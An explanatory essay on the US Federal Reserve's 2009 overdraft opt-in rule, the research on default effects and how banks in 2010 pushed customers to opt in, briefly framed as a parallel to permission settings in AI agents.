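# The US overdraft opt-in rule and what it suggests about auto-approve settings in AI agents

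## Overdraft fees, and why people tend to keep the setting they are given

An overdraft is a payment that a bank lets through, usually for a fee, although the customer's account holds too little money to cover it. Since 2010, under a rule the Federal Reserve adopted in 2009, US banks have needed a customer's consent before charging that fee on ATM withdrawals and one-time debit card purchases. The Federal Reserve expected most people to leave the new setting unchanged. But many banks campaigned for consent, and the customers who overdrew most were the most likely to give it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over the rule, studied a small set of large banks and found that 15.2 percent of all account holders had consented by the end of 2010, compared with 44.7 percent of those with more than ten overdrafts or returned payments in the first half of that year (CFPB,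 2013).

The overdraft case is now relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. An agent can ask its user for permission before each consequential action. A company that makes this the starting setting has chosen a protective default, meaning one that protects the user but that the user can change. Companies also offer modes in which the agent stops asking, and some invite users to switch. Overdraft coverage is a well-documented example of a protective default that firms had a reason to move people out of, and regulators later counted how many people moved.

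### How an overdraft arises

When a check exceeded the balance of an account, a bank manager used to decide whether to pay it as a courtesy or return it. Cash machines, which spread from the mid-1970s, and later debit cards made this impossible because the bank had to respond within seconds. According to the CFPB, banks could either refuse every withdrawal or purchase that exceeded the balance or build a system that approved some of them automatically. They built the system, which approved transactions up to an overdraft limit set for the account.

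Automated overdraft programs were still recent when regulators took them up. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC (2008), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, surveyed 462 banks and found that 69.4 percent of those with automated programs had started them after 2001. The median overdraft limit was $500, and 81 percent of the banks with these programs applied them to cash machines and card purchases as well as checks.

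Refusing a check has different consequences from refusing a card payment. By the time a check reaches the bank, the shop or landlord has usually accepted it as payment. If the bank returns it unpaid, the customer typically owes the bank a "non-sufficient funds" (NSF) fee, and the merchant often adds its own charge. A scheduled electronic payment, such as a monthly bill, usually draws the NSF fee too. The Federal Reserve's *Electronic Fund Transfers* (2009), the notice setting out the new rule, cited an industry survey that put the average merchant charge for a returned check at $25. It also noted that the bank generally charges the same amount whether it pays the check or returns it. So a customer whose bank covers a bad check pays the bank nothing extra and avoids the merchant's charge.

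A bank declines a card before the sale is complete, so nobody is left with an unpaid claim, and banks generally charge nothing for declining. If the bank covers the overdraft instead, the customer pays a fee but gets to make the purchase, which may matter a great deal at a pharmacy and very little at a coffee shop.

Many customers did not know they were making this trade. Participants in the Federal Reserve's consumer testing often believed the bank would decline a card when the money ran out, and in a poll by Consumers Union, an advocacy group, 48 percent thought this would happen at cash machines. The FDIC found that 88.8 percent of banks whose programs covered card purchases told the customer about the shortfall only after the transaction had gone through.

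### What an overdraft cost, and who paid

The price looks modest as a fee and enormous as interest. The FDIC's median fee was $27, and the median card purchase that triggered one was $20. Suppose that the customer borrows the whole $20 and repays it after seven days. The annual rate is the fee divided by the loan, scaled up from a week to a year:

$27 ÷ $20 × (365 ÷ 7) = 70.39, or about 7,039 percent.

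The example of a $20 overdraft repaid after a week comes from *When Nudges Fail* (Willis 2013), a law review article that is the fullest early account of the case. The annual rate depends heavily on the assumptions. The FDIC assumed repayment after two weeks and calculated a rate of 3,520 percent. A customer who already had $12 in the account would have borrowed only $8, and the annual rate for that one-week loan would have been roughly 17,600 percent. Nobody keeps such a loan for a year, and any flat fee on a tiny sum looks extreme as an annual rate, but the same calculation can be applied to the alternatives. *Overdraft/Bounced-Check Protection* (2009), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, put the interest on an ordinary overdraft line of credit at about 18 to 20 percent a year, or about seven cents on $20 for a week. Customers had to apply and qualify for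 a line of credit. Banks would also move money automatically from a linked savings account. Almost half of the banks that offered this charged no explicit fee for it, and the median fee among those that did was $5.

A customer could be charged several overdraft fees in one day. Willis repeats a newspaper's account of a customer who bought a cup of coffee, a few screws, a movie ticket and other things while a deposited check had yet to clear, and ended the day owing $238 in fees. The number of fees also depended on the order in which the bank processed the day's payments. If an account holds $100 and faces payments of $10, $15, $20 and $90, processing them from smallest to largest means only the $90 payment overdraws the account. Processing them from largest to smallest means the other three all do, so the customer pays three fees instead of one. A quarter of the banks in the FDIC's survey,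 and more than half of the large ones, processed payments from largest to smallest.

Banks took little risk in lending through overdrafts. They covered overdrafts mainly for accounts with regular deposits, and took the repayment and fee from the next deposit. Some customers never caught up and lost their accounts. According to research that Willis cites, unpaid overdrafts were the most common reason banks closed accounts against the holder's wishes.

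The banks in the FDIC's study population earned an estimated $1.97 billion from overdraft and nonsufficient funds (NSF) fees in 2006. This was 74 percent of their service charges on deposit accounts, but only about 6 percent of their total net operating revenue. The fees mattered much more to the banks' checking accounts than to their business as a whole, and the industry itself told the Federal Reserve that overdraft fees paid much of the cost of "free" checking.

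A small group of customers supplied most of this money. The FDIC obtained a year of records on 6.5 million accounts at 39 banks, and counted paid overdrafts and returned payments together:

| Overdrafts and returned payments in 12 months | Share of accounts | Average fees per account in the year | Share of all fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | almost 75% | $0 | 0% |
| 1 to 4 | almost 12% | $64 | about 7% |
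| 5 to 9 | 5.0% | $215 | about 9% |
| 10 to 19 | 4.0% | $451 | about 16% |
| 20 or more | 4.9% | $1,610 | about 68% |

The last three rows cover about 14 percent of the accounts and 93.4 percent of the fees. Accounts in the bottom row, fewer than one in twenty, paid more than two thirds of the fees. Accounts in low-income areas were about twice as likely as those in upper-income areas to be in the bottom row (7.5 against 3.8 percent).

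The 39 banks were not a random sample, and the FDIC warned against generalizing from them. Their records also include checks and scheduled payments, with cash machines and card purchases making up 48.8 percent of the transactions. But fees were so concentrated that neither limitation makes much difference to a bank's incentives. A bank gained nothing by persuading a customer who never overdrew to accept paid coverage, while an account in the bottom row was worth hundreds of dollars a year.

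Competition did not drive the fee down. Willis argues, based on internal bank documents that surfaced in a British regulator's market study, that this is because people who pay overdraft fees do not expect to overdraw. They therefore neither set up a cheaper backup in advance nor compare overdraft fees when they choose a bank. A lower fee would have won a bank few customers and cost it revenue.

### The default effect

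A default is whatever applies when a person does nothing. Much of policymakers' confidence in defaults comes from one American success, the automatic enrollment of employees in workplace retirement plans. Workers traditionally have to sign up for these plans, which Americans know as 401(k)s. Under automatic enrollment, the employer signs up every new worker and lets anyone opt out.

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health care and insurance company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically in April 1998. Those who did nothing put 3 percent of their pay into a money market fund. After 3 to 15 months on the job, 86 percent of the new employees were in the plan, compared with 37 percent of the previous year's recruits at the same point. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period on the same day, which might have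 explained some of the jump. But Madrian and Shea found almost identical participation (48.7 and 49.4 percent) in two earlier groups of employees, one with the waiting period and one whose wait the company had cut short. PLANSPONSOR's *Participation Increased Via Auto Enrollment, but Savings Rates Low* (2008), a trade press report, gives a similar result for about fifty plans administered by the investment company Vanguard, with 86 percent participation under automatic enrollment and 45 percent without it. The gain at Madrian and Shea's company was largest among young, low-paid, and black and Hispanic workers, who had been the least likely to sign up by themselves, and this made the result attractive to a regulator worried about poorer bank customers.

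In the same study, automatic enrollment also kept some people at a savings rate that didn't suit them, a drawback that enthusiasts have tended to overlook. Three quarters of the automatically enrolled savers stayed at the default 3 percent rate, which only about a tenth of other participants chose. Some of them would otherwise have saved more. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12 percent of the new employees were at 3 percent although they would have joined the plan anyway and picked another rate.

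The effect of automatic enrollment also weakens with time. In *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, a summary of 25 years of their own research, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) report that projecting from the first year at four large employers would suggest that automatic enrollment raises saving by 2.2 percent of pay. The estimate falls to 0.6 percent after they account for employees who would have signed up later, employer contributions that workers forfeit when they leave early, and withdrawals when workers change jobs. Even automatic enrollment, the model case, therefore raised long-run savings much less than it raised enrollment.

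Willis sorts the reasons people keep a default into three groups. One is the effort of switching, which she calls transaction barriers. For example, a customer may be able to start a subscription online in minutes but have to spend an hour on hold to cancel it. Some people keep a default only because they do not know they can change it.

Biases in judgment and decision-making are another reason people keep defaults. People tend to blame themselves more for harm caused by something they did than for harm caused by doing nothing, so some parents refuse a vaccine even when they know that refusing is riskier. Procrastination is another such bias, and retirement plans provide good evidence for it. Beshears and colleagues studied an employer that once required every new worker to state a contribution rate by a deadline, so workers could no longer keep a default by doing nothing. Participation in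 the third month was 28 percentage points higher than under the sign-up system that replaced it, and employees under the sign-up system took two and a half years to catch up. Most workers apparently wanted to save but kept putting off the form.

In the remaining group of explanations, the default shapes what people want. An employee who sees a default 401(k) contribution rate of 3 percent may take it as the company's advice, and Madrian and Shea found signs that many did. People may also come to prefer a setting after using it for a while.

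Not every default has these forces behind it. Willis cites an experiment in which the researchers removed nearly all of them. Switching was easy, free and obvious, participants had spent no time in the preset position, they had to decide during the session, and they had no reason to read the preset option as advice. The default had little or no effect on what they chose. This is a single laboratory result, but it fits the rest of the evidence, and it means that whoever designs the form and process around a default controls much of its strength.

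Willis calls a default *sticky* if more people stay in it than would end up there if it were not the default. For example, when telephone companies sold a maintenance plan for household wiring, 44 percent of customers bought it if they had to ask for it, and over 80 percent did if it was included unless they declined. A *slippery* default has no such effect, or a weaker one than its designers intended. Both terms depend on what people would have done otherwise, so counting how many stayed is not enough to show that a default was sticky.

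Until 2010, most banks benefited from customers' tendency to keep the setting they were given. In the FDIC's survey, 75.1 percent of banks with automated overdraft programs enrolled customers automatically, although customers could usually opt out. For transfers from a linked savings account, a cheaper form of protection, 94.7 percent of banks required customers to opt in. The Federal Reserve's rule reversed the default for overdrafts at cash machines and on one-time card purchases, so that customers had to opt in, and left banks to ask them whether they wanted to.

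## The 2009 rule: what the Federal Reserve required and expected

In February 2005 the Federal Reserve joined the other federal banking agencies in advising banks to obtain consent before covering overdrafts, or at least to give customers a clear way to opt out. In May 2008 its Board of Governors (the Board), together with the agencies that supervised savings associations and credit unions, proposed a binding right to opt out rather than an opt-in requirement. The right would have covered every kind of payment, including checks.

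The agencies received about 1,500 letters. Consumer groups, members of Congress and the FDIC wanted them to go further and require an opt-in. Most banks opposed the plan, and they and the regulator of national banks warned that customers who opted out would have more checks returned unpaid. Interviews that the Board commissioned in the autumn of 2008 gave this warning some support. Most participants said they would probably not opt out if the choice also applied to checks, but half said they would consider opting out if it covered only cash machines and one-time card purchases.

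In January 2009 the Federal Reserve therefore dropped the 2008 plan and proposed a narrower rule under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. The proposal covered only overdrafts from cash-machine withdrawals and one-time debit card purchases ("card overdrafts"). The Board asked for comments on two versions. Under the opt-out version, banks could charge for card overdrafts until the customer refused, but would have to repeat the opt-out notice in every statement period in which they charged a fee. Under the opt-in version, they could not charge for them until the customer agreed, but a customer who had agreed would get no further notices. The Board also asked about a hybrid that would require an opt-in only for new accounts.

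The second round of comments brought more than 20,700 letters, about 16,000 of them form letters. Consumer advocates, regulators and the great majority of individuals who wrote favored the opt-in, while most of the industry favored the opt-out. On November 12, 2009, the Board announced an opt-in rule for new and existing accounts. The rule took legal effect on January 19, 2010, and banks had to comply by July 1. From that day they needed consent before charging for card overdrafts on newly opened accounts, but they could keep charging on older accounts without consent until August 15.

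### What banks had to do

A bank first had to give the customer a notice describing its overdraft service, on paper or, if the customer agreed, electronically. The notice had to be separate from all other information and closely follow a model form. The Board required a separate notice because a bank could otherwise bury the terms in the account-opening papers, where a customer might consent to overdraft fees by signing to open the account.

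The customer then had to consent actively. A bank could take consent by mail, by telephone, online or in a branch, but a pre-ticked box did not count, and neither did a sentence above the signature that opened the account. The signature or tick had to concern overdrafts alone, and a customer with several accounts had to decide separately for each.

After a customer opted in, the bank had to confirm the choice in writing and tell the customer about the right to revoke it. The Board thought this especially important for consent by telephone, where customers might not realize what they had agreed to. Banks soon asked whether they could start charging before they sent the confirmation. In clarifications published in the Federal Register (2010) on June 4, the Board answered that they could charge only for transactions they paid after mailing or handing over the confirmation. Consumer groups had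 wanted banks to wait another five business days, but the Board refused because some customers would opt in only when they needed the money.

Customers could revoke consent at any time, in the same way they could give it, and the bank had to act "as soon as reasonably practicable". Either holder of a joint account could opt in or revoke consent for both.

Two further provisions protected customers who declined card coverage. A bank could not refuse to cover their checks because of that choice. It also had to give them the same account in every other respect, including fees, interest, minimum balance, online bill payment and type of card. To explain the need for equal terms, the Board gave the example of a bank that offered a free account to people who opted in and charged everyone else a monthly fee. Many customers would choose the free account because they did not expect to overdraw, and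 some of them would end up paying far more in overdraft fees.

Under the rule, a bank could still pay a card purchase that overdrew the account of a customer who had not opted in, and recover the amount, but it could not charge a fee for doing so. Banks cannot always prevent such overdrafts. For example, a bank may approve a purchase when the account has enough money, but a check may clear before the purchase settles. The industry asked for an exception for these cases, but the Board did not grant one. It reasoned that customers who had not opted in would expect not to pay these fees, and that banks were better placed than customers to fix the delays between approval and settlement.

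Even so, a card purchase could lead to a fee for someone who had not opted in. In one of the Board's June 2010 examples, a customer with a $50 balance makes a card purchase that settles at $60, and a $40 check arrives the same day. The bank processes the card purchase first. It may not charge for that overdraft, but it may charge $20 for the check, and another $20 if the account is still overdrawn on the fifth day. The $50 would have covered the check if the bank had processed it first.

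### Why checks and scheduled payments stayed outside

The Board left out checks and scheduled payments mainly because refusing them can cost the customer more than paying them. It also relied on interviews in which participants said they paid rent, utilities and other important bills by check or automatic payment, and used debit cards for things they could do without. Some consumer advocates wanted at least a right to opt out of check overdrafts, but the Board did not adopt one.

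This distinction worked less well for bills that people paid one at a time by debit card. The rule treated such a payment as a one-time purchase, so the bank might decline it. The Board accepted this because it thought recurring card payments would cover most of the bills customers wanted paid. Banks said that their systems could not tell recurring from one-time payments, and that merchants often labeled payments wrongly. The Board required banks to adapt their systems but allowed them to rely on the merchant's label.

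### The interviews and the model form

The Board hired the research firm ICF Macro to test the notices on consumers. The firm's *Design and Testing of Overdraft Disclosures* (2009) describes 38 hour-long interviews, held in four rounds between May and September 2009 in Tampa, Denver, Bethesda and Philadelphia. All participants had a checking account and made their household's main financial decisions. They thought aloud while reading a notice from the fictional Solar Bank, then answered questions about what it meant and what they would do. In the first two rounds, each participant saw both an opt-out and an opt-in notice, in varying order. The last two rounds used only the opt-in notice.

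Early versions of the notice confused people badly. In Bethesda, all nine participants at first thought the bank would cover no overdrafts, even on checks, unless they signed up. Four of them took "overdraft coverage" to mean that overdrafts would be free, and two still believed this after the interviewer corrected them. In Tampa, only three of nine had understood "one-time debit card transaction", and some of the others thought it meant a debit card that worked once. The final version dropped the word "coverage" and described the bank's "standard overdraft practices". It also replaced "one-time" with "everyday", which a Bethesda participant had suggested. In Philadelphia, nine of 11 participants understood the new term and ten knew they would pay a fee. Eight realized the bank would pay their checks, though two of them had to read the notice twice.

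Of the 26 participants in the first three rounds who said whether they would rather opt in or opt out, 21 preferred to opt in, often because they disliked finding themselves signed up for things. In Philadelphia, four of nine preferred automatic enrollment, though at least two of them seemed not to understand the question.

The Board was right to treat these answers as support for its rule, but they do not show that people wanted to go without card coverage. Someone can want to be asked and still say yes, and about half of the participants told ICF Macro that they would want the bank to pay their card overdrafts. Across the four rounds, 27 participants had paid an overdraft fee. Fourteen were glad the bank had let the payment through, 12 would rather it had refused, and one said it depended on the purchase. Some who wanted coverage wanted it only through a linked savings account or only for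 emergencies, and a few thought it was free. With so few interviews and a made-up bank, nobody could have predicted from them how many customers would opt in, but they gave the Board no reason to expect that nearly everyone would refuse.

The interviews produced Model Form A-9, a short notice that banks had to use or closely follow. The form opens with the bank's standard overdraft practices and mentions any linked account or credit line the bank offers, which "may be less expensive". It then separates the payments the bank covers by default, such as checks and automatic bill payments, from cash-machine and everyday card transactions, which the bank covers only if the customer asks. The bank fills in its highest fee in bold type, any daily charges, and the maximum number of fees per day or a statement that there is no maximum.

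The model notice ends with a tear-off slip on which the customer can ask for card coverage. The slip also has a line for declining coverage, which banks could leave out. Marking that line had the same legal effect as not returning the slip. ICF Macro removed the slip before testing the notice in Philadelphia because almost nobody said they would use it and some participants had misread it. The Board therefore tested its clearest notice without the slip that many customers would use to make their choice.

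Consumer groups wanted the form to include a statement that the alternatives "are less costly" and a chart comparing costs and annual rates. The Board answered that the statement might not always be true, that a chart would make the form longer and more confusing, and that people in its earlier tests of credit card disclosures had understood costs in dollars better than rates. The Board also did not require the form to mention that a declined card purchase normally costs nothing, although this was one of its main reasons for the rule. The CFPB published prototypes for a replacement form in 2017.

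### Why the Board expected the default to help

The Board's press release (Federal Reserve, 2009) presented the rule as a way to give people a choice. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, spoke of customers making "informed decisions", and Elizabeth Duke, the governor responsible for consumer affairs, of "an opportunity to avoid fees". The rule's text sets no target and gives no forecast for how many people would opt in, but the rule relies on the default effect. The Federal Reserve wrote that because of inertia and the difficulty of anticipating costs, people may end up badly off even when they have a choice. Inertia would leave people paying fees they would rather avoid under an opt-out, but would protect them under an opt-in.

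The Board supported this claim with a footnote citing two studies of retirement plans. One was Madrian and Shea's study of automatic enrollment. The other, *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, by Carroll, Choi and colleagues, covers the employer in the previous section that once made new workers choose a contribution rate. It shows that a firm can largely remove a default's influence by making people choose, which is less favorable to the rule. The Board cited the study only as evidence of the power of automatic enrollment.

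The Board's other reasons were specific to overdrafts. It cited the size of the fees, customers' surprise at them, and the small group of frequent overdrafters who paid most of them. It thought an opt-in "could therefore best prevent" these people from falling into a cycle in which each fee led to the next overdraft. This expectation mattered more than any other to the rule's success. It depended on frequent overdrafters keeping the default at least as often as other people, and the Board cited no evidence that they would. The retirement studies were not evidence of this, because employers that enroll workers automatically do not usually try to talk them out of the plan afterwards.

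### What the industry objected to

Banks argued that most customers valued the service. The American Bankers Association had surveyed people who had paid an overdraft fee in the past year and reported that 96 percent had wanted the payment covered. The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, reported that 80 percent of consumers would rather have a card declined than pay a $34 fee on a $5 purchase. Both results can be true, because the bankers asked about payments people had actually made, some of which may have been rent checks, while the advocates asked about a small purchase with a large fee. The Board acknowledged that some people would prefer to pay an occasional fee, but said they could opt in, if necessary after their first declined purchase.

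The industry also objected that an opt-in would lead banks to decline many card purchases that would not have ended up overdrawing the account. It said most purchases that banks approved on an insufficient balance cost the customer nothing, because a deposit arrived before the purchase settled. The Board replied, without giving figures, that the number of such purchases was hard to estimate, that faster processing would reduce it, and that banks had their own reasons to avoid embarrassing customers at the checkout.

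Banks also warned that losing fee income would end free checking. The Board conceded that some customers might face higher charges up front, but judged that clearer prices and the chance to avoid large fees were worth it. The industry also objected to covering existing accounts, saying that customers who overlooked the notice would be angry when their cards stopped working. The Board replied that, by one estimate, only about 14 percent of customers left their bank each year, so a rule covering only new accounts would leave most people unprotected for a long time. The objections did affect the timing. The industry had asked for 12 to 24 months to reprogram its systems, while consumer groups and others had asked for between 60 days and a year. The Board gave banks about seven and a half months from publication.

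### What the rule left open

The rule required banks to disclose the price of an overdraft and the number of fees they could charge in a day, but it did not limit either. The Board dropped a proposed ban on fees caused by temporary holds, such as those that gas stations place on a card for more than the final price. It also postponed any decision on the order in which banks processed payments. The rule did not address fees for declining a card, but the Board warned that they could be unfair, since declining costs a bank almost nothing.

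At the industry's request, the Board let banks collect consent before the new default began, as long as they met all the other requirements. An existing customer who received the notice in the spring of 2010 therefore still had overdraft coverage and had never experienced the new default. The model wording for these customers was that after August 15 the bank would stop paying card overdrafts "unless you ask us to", so they were deciding whether to keep something they already had.

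At account opening, a bank could require a decision on overdraft coverage through a forced choice, meaning a form or screen that the customer cannot get past without picking an option. The Board allowed this because it thought it impractical for a bank to set up an account one way and change it shortly afterwards. Consumer groups feared that staff would steer people toward the account with coverage. In response, the Board prohibited banks from moving customers who declined into an account with fewer features, and ruled that an unmarked form counted as a refusal. But a bank that required an answer did not have to accept an unmarked form, so its new customers could not keep the default of no coverage by doing nothing.

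Consent lasted until the customer revoked it or the bank ended the service. Consumer advocates asked for a reminder on statements, but the Board called this unnecessary for people who had chosen the service and received a confirmation. The opt-out version that the Board rejected would have given customers who overdrew often more notices of their right to stop, because it required a new one in every statement period with a fee. From January 2010, a separate rule required bank statements to show total overdraft fees for the period and the year.

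The Board also considered consent at the moment of purchase, when a customer would know the amount and the fee. Some banks wanted permission to offer it, and consumer groups wanted the Board to require it. The Board thought the technology was not yet ready at most shops and at other banks' cash machines, and worried that people deciding on the spot would lack essential information. It left the matter for later.

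The strict limits on the notice did not apply to other material a bank sent with it. A footnote allowed banks to describe their overdraft services in a separate document, and the Board confirmed in its June 2010 clarifications that this document could go in the same envelope. General bans on misleading advertising and deceptive practices still applied. The Board dropped a proposed requirement to send online customers to the exact page with the form, and did not require a toll-free number, because it reasoned that banks had an incentive to make opting in easy. It wrote few rules against pressuring customers to opt in. By June 2010, banks were already campaigning for consent, and consumer groups were complaining about their tactics. The Board said that it shared the groups' concerns and was continuing to monitor the marketing.

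## The 2010 campaign: how banks persuaded customers to opt in

Banks began asking for consent months before the new default started. Willis cites an estimate by the banking consultant Michael Moebs that card overdrafts earned banks $20 billion in 2009, and after August 15, 2010, banks could collect card overdraft fees only from customers who had opted in. CBS News' *Banks Pushing Customers to "Opt in" to Overdraft* relayed a New York Times report on the campaign before the rule took effect. In June the Consumer Federation of America (2010), an association of consumer groups, reviewed banks' opt-in forms and complained that bankers were asking customers to sign up for the most expensive overdraft coverage they sold.

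Much of the evidence about the campaign consists of marketing copy, press reports, and complaints from customers and bank employees, many of which appeared on the consumer website Consumerist. This material shows that particular banks used particular tactics, but it seldom shows how common a tactic was. Willis collected much of it and explained how each tactic removed or reversed a force that normally keeps people at a default. Her account gives plausible reasons why customers opted in, but no experiment isolates the effect of any one tactic, so it is unclear how many customers agreed for each reason. The CFPB's *Study of Overdraft Programs* (2013) found that opt-in rates differed widely between banks. Differences in the banks' methods could explain this, but so could differences in their customers.

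### Less effort to agree than to refuse

Changing a setting usually takes some effort, so many people leave it alone, but banks removed almost all of that effort. They mailed existing customers stamped, addressed cards with a box to tick, and some let customers agree by pressing a button at a cash machine. Willis also describes banks that stationed employees beside the machines to recommend coverage. Employees telephoned frequent overdrafters at home or approached them when they came into a branch for something else, and the customer only had to say yes. Nessa Feddis of the American Bankers Association, in *How to ace new Fed overdraft compliance rules*, gave bankers the example of a customer who calls from a restaurant and opts in so that the bank will pay for dinner.

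The Board's separate notice drew attention to the choice, so few customers could have kept the default simply because they did not know they could change it. Customers who ignored the notice then saw advertisements in their mail and email, on the bank's website and on its cash machines.

According to Willis, customers could stop the banks' calls and emails only by opting in. Even a customer who ticked "no" on an online form might see the question again, though her source for this is a Consumerist article about one bank, Chase. Keeping a default usually takes less effort than changing it, but the repeated requests reversed this because customers had to keep refusing and needed to opt in only once. The rule allowed this because it required banks to get consent only once and let them ask as often as they liked.

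Banks could also require an answer. At account opening, many used the forced choice that the Board had allowed, with the same number of boxes to tick for either option. When existing customers logged in to online banking, some banks showed them a screen they could not pass without accepting or refusing coverage. A forced choice prevents procrastination and makes keeping the default as much work as leaving it, but it does not by itself push people toward either answer. It does make the wording of the question and the advice of the person asking it matter more, and the bank controlled both.

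Banks often implied that customers had to answer when they didn't. People tend to feel less to blame for doing nothing, but this weakened that tendency, because someone who believes an answer is due may expect to regret not giving one. Public Service Credit Union headed a letter "Urgent notice" and told members that their signature was required. Another institution wrote that it needed to hear from customers to avoid interruptions in servicing their accounts. Willis points out that the Board's model slip, with one line for accepting and another for declining, also made it look as if customers had to choose.

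### "Stay protected" and "don't lose"

People generally weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size (loss aversion), and they value something more once they consider it theirs. Both tendencies usually lead people to keep a default, because leaving it means giving up something they have. Banks used these tendencies against the new default by asking customers to opt in before it took effect, when declining meant losing overdraft coverage they already had.

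6abc's *Consumer Reports* (July 1, 2010) quoted SunTrust telling customers that "it only takes a moment to stay protected" and Chase urging them not to "lose the convenience of this important feature". Lapeer County Bank & Trust, in Michigan, used "Don't lose" in the title of its web page on card coverage. In a news report that Willis quotes, a bank employee said customers would almost always agree if told that opting in would keep their account exactly as it was, because people were "scared of change".

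The word "keep" was accurate for existing customers in the spring of 2010 but misleading for people who opened an account after the new default began. Some banks continued to use it. Nearly three years later, Chase's online banking page still told customers that there was "no fee to keep the coverage".

Many banks also reversed the order of the options, putting "Yes" first, where the Board's model slip had put the line for declining first. Willis connects this to a theory that people think of more reasons for whichever option they consider first, which is ordinarily the position they already hold. By describing the benefits of coverage before mentioning the default, a bank could lead customers to consider coverage first instead. This is the most speculative link in her account, since it applies laboratory findings to bank forms that nobody tested in this way.

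Because banks asked early, customers also chose before they had tried the new setting. A few weeks of declined cards might have shown some customers that they could do without a purchase or pay for it more cheaply, while others might have found the declines intolerable.

Customers could also have taken the new default as a regulator's opinion that most people were better off without card coverage, but only if they knew it was the default. The model slip did not indicate which option applied if the customer did nothing. Chase obscured the default further by telling online customers that consent took effect immediately but that a refusal could take until the second business day, as though refusing meant switching something off. In a flyer, it said a banker could "remove this service". Some credit unions told members that most of them preferred to have the coverage.

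### A deadline that was not a deadline

The August 15 deadline applied only to banks. Customers could opt in on any later day, but banks advertised the date as if time were running out, which discouraged customers from delaying. Willis reproduces an example from the home page of Horizons North Credit Union. Finovate, a banking technology blog, noticed the same advertisement in July 2010 and reported that the credit union charged $25 per overdraft, with no limit on the number of fees.

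Columbia Journalism Review's *The Overdraft Racket Continues* (2010), a critique of press coverage of the campaign, quotes the New York Times on a letter Chase sent to customers. In large red type, Chase told them that their debit card might not work the same way "even if you just made a deposit". It added that after August 15 it would refuse everyday purchases that overdrew the account, "even in an emergency", and underlined those four words. Chase was right about the date, and a purchase could fail while a deposit was still clearing, but a customer who skimmed the letter could easily conclude that the card was about to stop working. A Chase spokesman told the Times that the bank wanted customers to make an informed decision.

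Consultants also suggested overcoming procrastination by offering customers a gift or cash for responding. In the advice Willis cites, customers would get the reward whichever answer they gave. This would still have brought replies from people who would otherwise have kept the default by doing nothing, though it may look fairer than paying people to opt in.

### Free today, with a fee later

People also tend to stay with defaults because they discount the future, giving less weight to distant or uncertain costs and benefits. A worker who joins a retirement plan loses some pay now for a benefit decades away, so not joining is tempting. With overdraft coverage, however, opting in brought the immediate benefit. Customers got peace of mind at once, and perhaps cash the same day, while the cost was a possible later fee that most did not expect to pay.

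Some banks told customers that opting in was free. Capital One said that "opting in is free and easy", and Wescom Credit Union gave "It's free" as a reason to do it. Opting in did cost nothing, but the overdrafts that might follow were not free. One customer reported that a TD Bank representative had offered him "free" overdraft protection by telephone and mentioned fees only to say that they would stay the same. A researcher at the Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit research organization, told Time magazine that many people in its focus groups thought choosing their bank's "protection" meant they would not pay an overdraft fee.

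The benefits that banks described were mostly emergencies, such as a car repair on a trip, a prescription, or a driver stranded at a gas station. Coverage was most valuable in these cases, and some customers no doubt wanted it for them. But banks decided whether to pay each overdraft, and according to a newspaper report that Willis cites, they refused about a third of the transactions that would have overdrawn an account. An article in Columbia Journalism Review recounts the experience of Mark Sorenson, a Dallas architect who was tired of overdraft fees and went to a Bank of America branch to turn card coverage off. The banker warned him that a gas station might place a hold on his account that would keep him from filling his tank, even if he had enough money in the bank. Sorenson had the impression that the bank had told the employee to say this.

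Once customers had opted in, the forces that usually keep people in a default kept them in overdraft coverage instead. Revoking consent took some immediate effort, and the benefit was avoiding a fee they did not expect to incur. The fee was also easy to miss. Willis cites a 2012 Pew survey in which about a quarter of people who had overdrawn learned of the overdraft from their account statement.

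### Perks and penalties, some of them imaginary

Willis argues that some banks broke the rule's requirement of equal account terms by offering benefits only to customers who opted in. SharePlus Federal Bank told these customers in a flyer that it might approve their card purchases before a deposit was available, and that they had until the end of the business day to deposit enough to cover a purchase. It warned that customers without overdraft coverage might need to make deposits "well in advance". Chase and TD Bank also offered this extra time. Checks could take up to eleven days to clear, so early access to a deposit could be valuable to someone living paycheck to paycheck.

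A bank could reply that extra time to cover an overdraft is part of an overdraft service, and that a customer whose purchases it declines has no overdraft to cover. This defense is weaker for early access to deposits, which is useful whether or not the customer wants to overdraw. Willis cites no regulator's decision on this. Whether or not it was legal, the perk did more than remove a barrier to opting in, because it made keeping the default less attractive.

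Banks also warned of costs that customers would not have faced by keeping the default. One institution advertised that customers could "save money by avoiding retailers' returned check fees", although the opt-in did not cover checks. Another said that its program protected them from the "cost and embarrassment" of declined transactions. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Survey finds low opt-in rate, high number of misperceptions* collects these and similar lines. The Center, the advocacy group whose poll the Board had considered in 2009, describes them as coming from a representative sample of banks, but it doesn't count how many banks used each claim. In *Do consumers really want high-cost bank overdraft fees debit cards*, the Center also complained that banks left out the most helpful facts, namely that a declined purchase was free and that a linked savings account or line of credit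 was cheaper. The required notice had to mention any such alternatives that the bank offered, but telephone calls did not.

Some of this confusion came from customers' own experience. They paid a fee when a check or scheduled payment failed, and some prepaid cards charged for declined purchases. Banks had also long called their debit cards "check cards", so customers could reasonably assume that a declined card payment would cost money.

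Some customers may have opted in without realizing it. One told Consumerist that when she called her bank about something else, the representative offered to "do me the favor" of adding overdraft protection, then added it without asking. Several bank employees wrote that their managers required them to use deceptive pitches, and a branch manager reported quitting over it. These are individual accounts, but regulators later found similar practices at some banks in enforcement cases.

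Surveys suggest that the problem went beyond a few complaints. In Pew's 2012 survey, more than half of the people who had paid a card overdraft fee in the past year did not believe they had opted in, and another 8 percent did not know. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Releases 2nd Report on Consumer Experiences With Overdraft* (2014) again put the share who did not believe they had opted in at more than half. Willis thinks people were unlikely to underreport opting in, because the banks had marketed it as the sensible choice. But someone who ticked a box while opening an account might have forgotten it two years later, and a survey cannot distinguish this person from one who never agreed.

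### The customers banks wanted most

Banks tried hardest to persuade customers who had overdrawn before. The FDIC had found that these customers paid most of the fees. Banks could advertise to every customer cheaply, but a phone call or a conversation in a branch was worth an employee's time only if the customer was likely to overdraw.

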